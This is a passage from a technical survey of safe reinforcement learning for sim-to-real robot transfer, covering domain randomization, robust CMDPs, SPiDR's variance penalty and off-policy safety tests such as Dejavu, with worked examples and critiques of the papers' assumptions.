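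Pessimism works only if the networks' estimates differ where they are wrong. The networks learn from the same relabelled costs, so an error in the inverse model affects all of them in the same way. If this model returns an action of 1 for every movement above 0.5, every network learns that those movements have zero cost, and the standard deviation across the networks is close to zero. Training several inverse models may help if they extrapolate differently. A few real recordings of faster movements would reveal the error, but the cart would have to exceed its action limit to make them.

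## Training with a safety margin when no real data are available

The corrections described so far all need recordings from the real system. In zero-shot transfer there are none, so engineers can't measure the mismatch between the simulator and the real system. They can only train the policy to stay far enough below the cost limit in simulation to make up for the simulator's errors.

### Averaging over many simulators

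In domain randomization, which roboticists have used since about 2017, engineers draw the physical parameters $\xi$ of each simulated version, such as friction or motor strength, from a distribution $\mu$. As and colleagues write the version with a cost limit as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

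Ordinary CMDP solvers can handle this problem because they only need runs from many versions of the simulator in parallel. A primal-dual solver maximises $J-\eta(C-d)$ and raises the multiplier $\eta$ while the cost value $C$ exceeds the limit $d$. Another solver, CRPO, checks the estimated cost before each update. If the estimate is above $d$, the update lowers the cost; otherwise, it raises the reward.

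However, the limit applies only to the average cost value across versions of the robot. For example, three versions of the falling robot with fall probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per step have cost values of 0.331, 0.497 and 0.664, which average 0.498. The policy passes with a limit of 0.6, but it is unsafe if the real robot resembles the third version. A policy can pass even when most versions exceed the limit. If 80% of them have a cost value of 0.664 and the rest 0.331, the average is 0.598.

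Widening the range of parameters does not necessarily help. Adding versions with fall probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.04 gives two more cost values, 0.198 and 0.798, and the average of all five is still 0.498. Similarly, As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle parameter in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy violated the limit in the test simulator every time.

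### Imposing the limit on the worst version

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case over a set $U$ of possible dynamics:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in U}J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in U}C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

If the real dynamics are in $U$, any policy that meets this constraint is safe on the real system. The falling robot no longer meets it, because its worst version has a cost value of 0.664.

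The worst dynamics for reward may differ from the worst for cost. Suppose a cart has to drive up to a wall quickly and stop, and its motor may be weak or strong. With the weak motor, the policy has a reward value of 50 and a cost value of 2, because the cart is slow and rarely hits the wall. With the strong motor, the values are 80 and 6, so the weak motor is the worst case for reward and the strong motor is the worst for cost.

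This matters for solvers that combine reward and cost into a single score, $J-\eta(C-d)$. With $d=5$ and $\eta=1$, the score is 53 for the weak motor and 79 for the strong one, so a search for the version with the lowest score picks the weak motor. The policy is within the limit there, so the solver does not raise $\eta$, and the collisions with the strong motor have no effect on training. To enforce the limit, the algorithm has to search separately for the worst reward and the worst cost.

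Even one such search takes a lot of computation. Trying five values for each of ten physical parameters would require almost ten million versions, and the worst version changes whenever the policy does. Researchers have therefore solved linear programs to find the worst dynamics or trained a second policy, an adversary, to produce them. Robust methods have seen little practical use, according to As and colleagues, because engineers would have to change their training software considerably. RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, is one of the more scalable methods. It gives bad outcomes more weight in the value estimates but has no formal safety guarantee.

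Performance also drops. To meet the limit of 0.6 in the worst version, the walking robot has to reduce its fall probability there from 0.02 to about 0.015, perhaps by walking more slowly. If the real robot falls with probability 0.005 under the original policy, that policy was already safe and the robot slows down unnecessarily.

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, prove a performance guarantee for worst-case training, restricted to linear systems with normally distributed noise in which the policy sees only noisy measurements. Their training method minimises the largest gap, over all simulators in the set, between the policy's total cost and the lowest cost achievable in that simulator. On the real system, this gap grows at most like $\sqrt{\delta H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of the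 run and $\delta$ measures the complexity of the set. Making the run four times as long therefore roughly doubles the bound on the total gap and halves the bound on the gap per step.

The proof assumes that the real system is one of the simulators in the set and is stable without any control. A walking robot is not stable without control, since it falls over when its motors are off. The "cost" in the proof is the quantity the policy minimises, which grows with the squares of the measurements and actions, so the result does not enforce a separate cost limit. Hu and colleagues explain why comparable guarantees for domain randomization are hard to get. An earlier proof needed a constant chance of drawing a simulator very close to the real system, which is unrealistic when the parameters are continuous.

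### Disturbing the policy's actions

Engineers may not know which physical parameters to vary. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) disturbs the policy's actions during training instead, on the grounds that a change in friction or mass acts like an extra disturbance. It extends *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), which trains a "guide" policy to move around safely in simulation without a task. The guide then protects a "student" policy while the student learns the real task.

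One of their three disturbances is an adversary that tries to raise the guide's cost. The simulator receives the mixture

$$a=(1-w)\,a_{\text{guide}}+w\,a_{\text{adversary}},$$

where $w$ sets the strength. The other two methods replace the adversary with random noise or reward the guide for keeping its actions varied.

Suppose the cart that moves half as far in reality takes actions between −1 and 1, and the guide chooses 0.8. With $w=0.5$, an adversary that chooses 0 reduces the action to 0.4, which produces the same movement as the weak real motor. With $w=0.2$, the action stays between 0.44 and 0.84, so the guide never encounters the real movement in training. But $w=0.5$ also lets the adversary turn 0.8 into −0.1, so the guide has to be safe even when the cart rolls backwards. No value of $w$ can reproduce a side wind, because every action moves the cart along its rail.

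Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide is safe in every possible target system if it is safe in all dynamics within some distance $r$ of the simulator. The proof assumes that both systems accept the same actions, that the possible target dynamics form a bounded set, and that the cost limit in simulation is no higher than the real one. It also requires a way to translate real states into simulated ones without losing any information that affects the cost value. After this translation, $r$ is the largest distance between the simulator and any possible target system. Engineers without real data don't know $r$, and a formula linking it to $w$ exists only for special cases, so Zubia and colleagues test different strengths empirically.

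A guide with no task can satisfy any cost limit by standing still, which would teach the student nothing. The training reward therefore includes a bonus for the distance the guide moves at each step. Zubia and colleagues report that disturbed guides tended to have lower worst-case costs without doing worse overall, and that some allowed the student to learn without violations.

The test environments always offered an action with zero cost, but a robot in mid-stride may have no such action. The guide takes over from the student only after the first cost occurs. This is reasonable if the cost limit permits several small violations, such as brief visits to a hazard zone. But if the cost is the number of falls, the guide takes over only after the robot has fallen.

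### Bounding the effect of a known omission

Engineers sometimes leave part of the system out of the simulator on purpose. For example, a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. A simpler simulator can let the policy set the tilt instantly, so training only involves position and speed. On the full system, a separate controller turns the drone towards the tilt the policy outputs.

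*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) bounds the extra risk this creates. In a cascade system, an inner state (the tilt) affects an outer state (the position), but not the other way round. The policy must keep the outer state inside a safe set for $T$ steps.

Training limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. After transfer, the actual tilt lags behind the commanded one. Let $e_t$ be the expected tracking error at step $t$. Rabiei and colleagues assume that the controller shrinks this error by a factor $\alpha<1$ at each step, while every change in the command adds up to $\beta$ times its size. They also assume that an error in the inner state changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most $L$ times that error,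 measured in total variation. Adding up these differences over the run gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for all }T\text{ steps})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D),$$

where $e_0$ is the initial tracking error and $D$ bounds the total expected change in the command. The factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ appears because each error lingers, contributing $1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots$ times its original size.

This bound uses quantities that engineers can measure without flying the policy. Since position does not affect tilt, they could test the tilt controller on a stand. But the bound covers only tracking errors. It assumes that the simple model would predict the drone's movement perfectly given the actual tilt, so it leaves out errors from wind or drag.

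The guaranteed probability also falls quickly. Suppose gusts change the drone's sideways speed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s per step. Then $L$ is about 4 per radian near hover for the paper's 1 kg drone, which acts 20 times a second. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, $e_0=0$ and $\delta=0.025$, the guaranteed probability is $0.975-4D$, which reaches zero once the commanded tilt has changed by a total of about 14 degrees. One gentle start and stop at a tilt of 3.5 degrees would involve that much change.

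In the experiment, the simulated drone had to fly to a target on the edge of the safe set. Rabiei and colleagues tried controllers with natural frequencies from 2 to 12 rad/s (a measure of how fast they respond) and damping ratios from 0.2 to 1.0, using 100 starting points for each. Violations occurred only when the frequency was at most 5 rad/s and the damping ratio at most 0.6, where the tracking error was also highest.

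The result supports the idea that better tracking preserves safety, but the theorem does not cover this experiment. The published equations for the drone contain no noise, so even a tiny error in tilt gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite $L$ exists. The training constraint also differs from the one in the proof because it divides the discounted number of unsafe steps by $T$ before comparing it with 0.025. In a run of 200 steps, this permits about five unsafe steps, whereas the proof's constraint permits an expected 0.025.

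### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization but raises the cost of steps on which the simulated versions disagree. It starts from the Wasserstein bound on the cost value, now averaged over the versions:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

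The last term depends on the states and actions the policy visits, so engineers can add it to the cost of each step. As and colleagues use the largest mismatch over all versions:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi}D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a).$$

Any policy whose average penalised cost value is at most $d$ provably also has a real cost value of at most $d$. The proof relies on the assumptions behind the Wasserstein bound and also requires that at least one policy can meet the penalised limit.

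The penalty is larger than necessary. A penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ per step would be enough, because adding up the costs over a run already multiplies a constant penalty by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the published formula gives 100 times that amount. The excess doesn't affect the safety proof, and it makes little difference in practice because engineers can't calculate the penalty without real data.

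SPiDR therefore replaces the penalty with $\lambda v(s,a)$. From the same state and action, $n$ randomly drawn versions each produce a next state $s'_i$, and

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\text{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

adds up the variances of the coordinates $j$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw the simulator versions in which the policy will run, and give each one an ensemble of $n$ further versions.
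2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward, cost and next state in the version where it is running.
3. Apply the same action from the same state in the $n$ other versions and calculate $v$ from their next states.
4. Store the step with the cost $c+\lambda v$, and continue from the next state of the running version.
5. Update the policy with any CMDP solver, as in ordinary domain randomization.

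If three versions of the cart move by 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the action, an action of 0.8 produces movements of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.027. For an action of 0.2, the variance is 16 times smaller. The cart needs four times as many of these small steps to cover the same distance, but their total penalty, ignoring discounting, is a quarter as large, so the penalty favours slow driving.

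On three tasks, As and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 128. From $n=8$ upwards, the policy stayed within the limit on all three. Up to $n=32$, the extra simulation made training only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomization. The method also worked when the policy saw only camera images, on a cart-pole task in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The penalty used the simulator's full state, but the trained policy did not need it.

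### What happened on the benchmarks and the robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR on six sim-to-sim tasks. In each task, the test simulator differed from the training versions in some aspect that stayed fixed during training.

| Task | Safety limit on | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Cart position | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speed | Motor strength | Torso length |
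| Four-legged runner | Joint angles | Strength of some motors | Torso density, friction, strength of other motors |
| Humanoid | Joint angles | Hip motor strength | Friction, knee motor strength |
| Point robot | Collisions and hazard zones | Motor strength | Mass, damping |
| Race car | Collisions and leaving the arena | Parameters of a simple car model | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

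SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks. Domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks but exceeded the limit with the race car.

The team ran hardware tests on a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a target without hitting tyres, and the cost of a collision rose with its kinetic energy. Each policy drove five trials. The policy trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the track. It also earned less reward than SPiDR's policy because it often overshot the target, while SPiDR's slower policy did not.

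For the Go1, a step incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint went past 75% of its angle limit, since legs that swing too far can collide with each other. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit over ten trials per policy and followed every command without falling. RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RAMU because it trained in a single simulator without randomization, and As and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. SPiDR also met the limit on the Go1 when trained with a different learning algorithm, PPO, so the result does not depend on one particular algorithm.

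The hardware results show that a margin need not reduce performance much. When it does, the penalty has usually ruled out states that are safe in reality but hard to predict. As and colleagues compared the penalty with the simplest kind of margin, a lower cost limit during training. On the real car, lowering the training limit to 7.5 and then to 0 reduced the cost, but not enough to meet the real limit. At 0, the solver could not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A lower limit treats every state the same, so it reduces performance where the simulator is accurate without specifically discouraging the policy from visiting states where the simulator is inaccurate.

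### When every version makes the same mistake

The variance $v$ shows where the simulated versions disagree with each other. It cannot show where they all disagree with the real system.

Suppose the real cart slides 0.3 per step down a slope towards a drop, but every simulated version has a level rail. With the motor off, the cart stays still in every version, whatever the motor strength, so the variance is zero and SPiDR adds no penalty. The policy can learn that doing nothing is the safest action, and on the real slope the cart slides off the end. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty stays zero.

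As and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They require the real next-state distribution to lie within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of the average simulated one, and the same for every simulated version. Each state and action must also produce some minimum spread of next states, and the state space must be bounded. Under these conditions they prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)\le C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

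The term $C_2\varepsilon$ is the part of the mismatch that $v$ may miss. Because of the minimum spread, $v$ is never zero, so a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the other terms as well. In the slope example, the spread is zero and the KL divergence is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The last two terms are a problem even when the assumptions hold, because they grow with the number of states, which the proof treats as finite. With only ten states, $n=8$ and 95% confidence, $\sqrt{C_3/n}$ is about 4.2 times the largest possible distance between two states, so the bound holds for any simulator, however inaccurate. A robot has far more than ten states, so the theorem gives no usable value of $\lambda$ for the ensemble sizes in the experiments.

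The benchmarks are better evidence because the test simulators included effects that training left out. SPiDR probably handled them because they mattered in the same states as the effects it varied. On the cart-pole task, As and colleagues found that $v$ was highest when the pole was almost upright and the motor was pushing. In those states, a small difference in either motor strength or pole length has a large effect. The slope is harder to handle because it matters even when the motor is off, and varying the motor strength has no effect then.

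The variance also includes ordinary randomness in the next state. In the two-action example that As and colleagues use to argue against domain randomization, all simulated versions are identical, so the variance comes entirely from this randomness. With states numbered 1 and 2, $v$ is about 0.2475 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one, so the penalty is slightly higher for the action that would have been safe. The penalty can still prevent the violation by using up part of the cost limit, but here it works only as a uniform margin.

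### Choosing the size of the penalty

The theorem doesn't give a value for $\lambda$, so As and colleagues recommend a procedure for choosing it. Engineers first record the typical size of $v$ during training, then choose a range of $\lambda$ for which the penalty $\lambda v$ is about as large as the cost, roughly 1 per step. On the real system, they start with the largest value in the range and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit.

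On a simulated cart-pole task, $\lambda=0.6$ met the limit for every range of motor strength that As and colleagues tried, with some loss of reward. But the right value depends on the units of the state and the size of $v$, so it doesn't carry over to other systems. On the real race car, they tested $\lambda$ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and singled out 45 as both safe and effective.

They also compared the penalty $\lambda v$ with the actual difference between training and test costs. The average penalty should exceed this difference, and it did on all six simulated tasks, though only barely on the humanoid. Engineers can make this comparison only when they can measure the cost on the target system.

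As and colleagues argue that the procedure keeps the first real run safe as long as the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, and that later runs only improve performance. Whether it is large enough depends on how well the engineers know the simulator's accuracy. Tangri and Calliess also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy on the actual system. Each lower $\lambda$ produces a new policy, and in this procedure the engineers learn its real cost only by running it.

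## Testing a candidate before it runs on the real system

Engineers need to estimate a candidate policy's cost value on the real system before it replaces the baseline policy. They can test the candidate in a simulator or study recordings of the baseline, which reflect the real dynamics but come from a different policy. They can also combine the two, or add a few real trials of the candidate.

### Statistical verification in the simulator

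In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) run their policies on hardware only after a statistical test in simulation. For each scenario, they draw a starting state at random from a chosen region, add random disturbances, and check whether the policy breaks a limit or earns too little reward. After enough independent scenarios without a failure, they can say with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of such scenarios.

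Testing starts in an ellipsoidal region where a simple linear controller is provably safe, as long as a linear model of the system is accurate. If a scenario fails, the procedure adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test from zero. If the policy passes, the procedure enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the test, until the region can't grow along any axis.

The final region was 6.14 times the size of the initial one for a cart-pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is much larger mainly because its state has 12 coordinates instead of four. If both figures are volumes, the axes grew by about 57% on average in both systems.

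Four policies trained with more standard reinforcement learning failed the test even in the initial region. They broke the limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios on the cart-pole and 5.3% to 47.6% on the quadrotor, although their training rewards had levelled off. On hardware, the verified policies balanced the cart-pole and flew the quadrotor between waypoints, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. The linear controller failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on.

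However, the 1% figure applies only to simulated scenarios. Curcio and colleagues also tried policies from the first training stage, which had passed the same test on the initial region. One of the two cart-pole policies failed to stabilise the system, and neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. A larger region may well help, but these failures show that a policy can pass the test and still fail when the dynamics change. The test's random disturbances were small errors in sensor readings and actions, which don't cover a wrong mass or an effect missing from the simulator. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link to real-world guarantees to future work.

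### Reweighting the baseline's runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. A cruder check measures how closely the candidate's actions match the recorded ones, but a policy can match almost all of them and still make one mistake that causes a fall. *Physical AI* cites a comparison of six versions of a robot policy in which action matching had an average correlation of 0.31 with real success. For simulated trials with realistic images, the correlation was 0.92.

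Importance weights make better use of the recordings. Suppose a robot chooses between a fast and a slow step. A fast step has a cost of 1 with probability 0.10, and a slow one with probability 0.02. The baseline $\pi_b$ chooses each half the time, so its expected cost per step is 0.06. The candidate $\pi_c$ would choose the fast step 60% of the time. Engineers can therefore weight each recorded fast step by $0.6/0.5=1.2$ and each slow one by $0.4/0.5=0.8$. The weighted average is $0.5\times1.2\times0.10+0.5\times0.8\times0.02=0.068$, which is the candidate's expected cost per step.

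Over a whole run, the weights multiply:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_c(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad C_{p^\star}(\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{p^\star,\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\rho_t\,c_t\Big].$$

The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Both policies face the same real dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, and engineers can compute it without knowing $p^\star$ or having a simulator. The method is called per-decision importance sampling because the weight on each cost includes only the actions up to that step, since later actions cannot affect a cost that has already occurred.

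The baseline must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If it always takes the same action in a given state, its data can't be used to evaluate a candidate that takes a different one. The baseline therefore has to act partly at random on the real system, and do so safely. Engineers also need the baseline's action probabilities, which robot datasets rarely include, according to *RoboFQE* (2026), a method for evaluating camera-based robot policies from recordings.

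Long runs make the estimate unreliable because a few rare runs get large weights while the weights of most others shrink toward zero. If there are two actions, and the baseline picks the first with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6, a run in which the baseline picks the first action 20 times in a row has a weight of $1.2^{20}$, about 38. Such a run happens about once in a million. After 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, a run with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of about one billionth.

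The average weight is still exactly 1, but it depends on extremely rare runs that the engineers will almost certainly never record. Without those runs, the estimate leaves out nearly all the cost of the later steps, so the candidate looks safer than it is. Discounting does not solve this, because the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, while discounting with $\gamma=0.99$ shrinks the squared terms by a factor of only 0.98. *Marginalized Off Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the variance tends to be too high for the estimate to be useful, especially on long runs.

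### From an estimate to a deployment rule

A candidate with an estimated cost of 4.8 could easily have a true cost above the limit of 5, so the estimate alone is not enough to approve it. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh addressed this with high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which uses the baseline's runs to calculate a bound on the candidate's value that holds with a chosen probability. HCPI deploys the candidate only if the bound meets a threshold. Later work extended the test to general constraints.

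Tangri and Calliess identify two weaknesses in HCPI: engineers must fix the amount of data before the test, and the exact versions of the test are conservative. The guarantee also applies to each test separately, so the chance of at least one unsafe deployment grows with every test. With an error probability of 7.5% per test, the combined bound on that chance exceeds 100% after 14 tests.

Tangri and Calliess propose a successor called Dejavu. Engineers train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for moving too far from it. They then freeze the candidate and score each real run of the baseline:

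$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t.$$

$H$ is the length of the run, and clipping at $\rho_{\max}$ prevents a single run from dominating the result. If each step costs at most $c_{\max}$, the score lies between 0 and $w=\rho_{\max}c_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. In the experiments, $\rho_{\max}$ was about 2.72, so $w$ is about 272 for runs of 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.99$.

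The next step is an upper bound on the average score. Let $Y_n=X_n/w$, so that each value lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the average of $Y$ could be as high as $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will be lower:

$$K_n(m)=K_{n-1}(m)\,\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ may depend only on earlier runs. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Engineers can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the capital has reached $1/\alpha$. The upper bound $U_n$ is $w$ times the highest $m$ they can't rule out.

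Because "ever" covers the whole game, engineers can check the bound after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, checking repeatedly would raise the chance of a false pass. The candidate replaces the baseline when

$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d.$$

The added term allows for costs after step $H$. It is 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps but 36.6 for runs of 100 steps. One benchmark has runs of 100 steps and a cost limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass the published rule there. The experiments presumably left the term out, since runs in that benchmark end after 100 steps and have no later costs.

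The test needs a lot of data because $w$ is much larger than the limit. With $d=5$ and an error probability of 1.9%, a run with no cost raises the relevant capital by less than 1%, so a candidate would need about 430 recorded runs to pass even if none of them had any cost.

### An error budget for an unlimited series of tests

Tangri and Calliess allow an error probability of 7.5% for all tests together, however many there are, and another 2.5% for the chance that the initial baseline was unsafe. They can't give every test the same error probability, because the total would eventually exceed any limit. Instead, they group the tests into streams, one for each baseline policy. The streams receive 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the 7.5%, and these fractions add up to 1.

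In the first stream, the first test has an error probability of 1.9%. If the candidate fails, the engineers reuse the recordings to test later candidates against the same baseline, with error probabilities of 0.94%, 0.31% and so on. If the candidate passes, its 1.9% carries over to the next stream, where the first test has an error probability of 2.7%. If every candidate passes, the error probability approaches 4.8% instead of falling to zero.

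The carry-over is valid because the only error that matters is deploying an unsafe candidate. Passing a safe candidate uses up none of the test's allowance. If the candidate that passed was unsafe, the failure has already happened, and the guarantee only limits the probability of ever having one.

The theory also requires that the candidate not depend on the recordings used to test it. Engineers can't use recordings from the current baseline to correct the simulator and then test the new candidate on the same recordings. If a candidate fails, they also can't lower the simulated cost limit for the next one, because the failure depends on those recordings. They can use recordings from earlier baselines to make these changes.

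### What a better simulator changes

The score $X$ is computed only from costs measured on the real system and the action probabilities of two known policies, so a bad simulator cannot make the bound wrong. It can only produce bad candidates, which either exceed the limit and should fail, or come so close to it that they need a lot of data to pass.

If $s$ is the slack between the candidate's expected score and the limit, the expected number of runs is at least about

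$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{w-d}{s}.$$

Suppose the limit is 5 and the candidate's real cost value is 4, so the slack $s$ is 1. At an error probability of 1.9%, the test needs at least 2,100 runs of 1,000 steps on average, or about 12 hours at 50 steps a second. Halving the slack doubles the number of runs. When the scores vary a lot, another part of the bound dominates, and halving the slack roughly quadruples the data needed.

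Tangri and Calliess prove that the slack is at least the margin between the real and simulated cost limits, minus the sim-to-real gap and the small term for late costs. They bound the sim-to-real gap with the total-variation version of the simulation lemma, which is usually far too loose. In their experiments, the two limits were also equal, so the formula did not guarantee any positive slack.

Engineers could use a simulated cost model to reduce the variance of the estimate, as in doubly robust estimation. Tangri and Calliess decided against this because it would triple the range of possible scores, which would weaken every test, including those where the model was poor.

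### Three benchmarks

The experiments were sim-to-sim tests, with 20 random seeds for each benchmark. Tangri and Calliess chose differences that made the training simulator too optimistic.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run forward | Drive to a goal | Cross a small grid |
| Cost of 1 for | Speed above 3.21 m/s | Entering a hazard | Each visit to an icy tile |
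| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main changes in the target system | Stronger motors, less damping | Stronger motors, less damping, delayed actions | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| Target steps used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |

The experiments compared Dejavu with HCPI, with SPiDR's variance penalty, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trained directly in the target system. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. The other three methods stayed safe, and Dejavu earned the most reward among them. HCPI barely improved on the initial policy.

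The comparison does not show how much of Dejavu's advantage over HCPI comes from the better test. Each Dejavu candidate trained for 4.1 million simulated steps, while each HCPI candidate came from a single CPO update based on 64 runs in the target system. HCPI was also allowed a 7.5% error probability in every test, which is more lenient than the 7.5% total Dejavu was allowed across its whole series of tests.

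SPiDR used no target data in the final comparison, but Tangri and Calliess had already tuned its penalty strength by trying four or five values on three versions of each target system. They kept the value that gave the most reward among those with the fewest violations. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but its 9.57 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity would take about 53 hours at 50 steps a second.

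### When the clip changes the answer

Dejavu's guarantee assumes that the weights never exceed $\rho_{\max}$. In the example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, picking the same action six times in a row is enough to break this assumption, since the weight reaches $1.2^6$, or about 2.99. Clipping then lowers the score, so $U_n$ can be too low.

The average unclipped weight is 1 at every step, so engineers can check the assumption by averaging the clipped weights. Tangri and Calliess call this average at step $t$ the retained mass $\varrho_t$. If it is below 1, the clip has taken effect. They prove that

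$$0\le C^H-\mathbb{E}[X]\le c_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(1-\varrho_t),$$

where $C^H$ is the candidate's real cost value over the first $H$ steps. In their experiments, the mean retained mass was below 1 on every benchmark. The table shows how large the bound on the bias would be if the retained mass equalled its mean at every step.

| Benchmark | Mean retained mass | Bound on the bias | Cost limit |
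|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| PointGoal | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The actual bounds are probably smaller, because retained mass can only fall during a run, discounting gives the early steps more weight, and the bound assumes that every clipped step has the maximum cost. But the paper reports only the mean, and on HalfCheetahVelocity even a tenth of the figure in the table would be a large part of the limit. Tangri and Calliess's measurements contradict their claim that the penalty for moving away from the baseline makes the assumption hold in practice. The theorem therefore does not cover the safe benchmark results, which are empirical evidence for Dejavu.

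The bias is worst for candidates that behave very differently from the baseline. If a collision occurs only in runs with a weight of 10, the clip reduces the weight to 2.72, so the score includes only 27% of the collision's cost.

Clipping each step's ratio separately would be worse. With a clip of 1 per step, the score could never exceed the baseline's cost, so the test would miss any extra danger from the candidate. It would be better to add $c_{\max}\sum_t\gamma^t(1-\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max}))$ to each run's score. The expected score would then be at least the candidate's cost over $H$ steps, whether or not any ratios are clipped, and the range of possible scores would be no wider. But a candidate would need enough extra slack to cover the added amount, and few might pass on these benchmarks.

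Tangri and Calliess say Dejavu's main limitation is the amount of data it needs. They also assume independent runs from a fixed distribution of starting states, under dynamics that never change. A machine that works continuously without resets does not provide such runs, and wear can make old recordings misleading.

### Combining recordings with simulated runs

Dejavu uses the simulator only to produce candidates. Engineers can also use the simulator to evaluate a candidate, by running it there and reweighting the results. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) multiplies each simulated reward by the ratios $p^\star(s'\mid s,a)/\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ of all the steps leading up to it. The method learns these ratios from real and simulated data, much as H2O does for training.

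With a real Kinova robot arm, the simulator's estimate of a controller's performance was off by about 30%, and the correction reduced the error to about 20%. But the ratios multiply over a run, as the action weights do. If each estimated ratio is 1% too high, the weight after 100 steps is 2.7 times its correct value. The paper's error bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the researchers kept their runs to about 100 steps.

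Marginalized importance sampling avoids these products by weighting states instead of whole runs. The cost value depends only on how often the candidate visits each state-action pair and what each visit costs, so engineers need just one ratio per pair, the one that the coverage constant $\kappa$ limits. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) reports that the approach also greatly improves other estimators based on importance weights.

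This ratio is hard to learn because there are no real runs of the candidate. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use the simulator to split it in two:

$$\frac{d^\star_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}=\frac{\hat d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}\cdot\frac{d^\star_\pi(s,a)}{\hat d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

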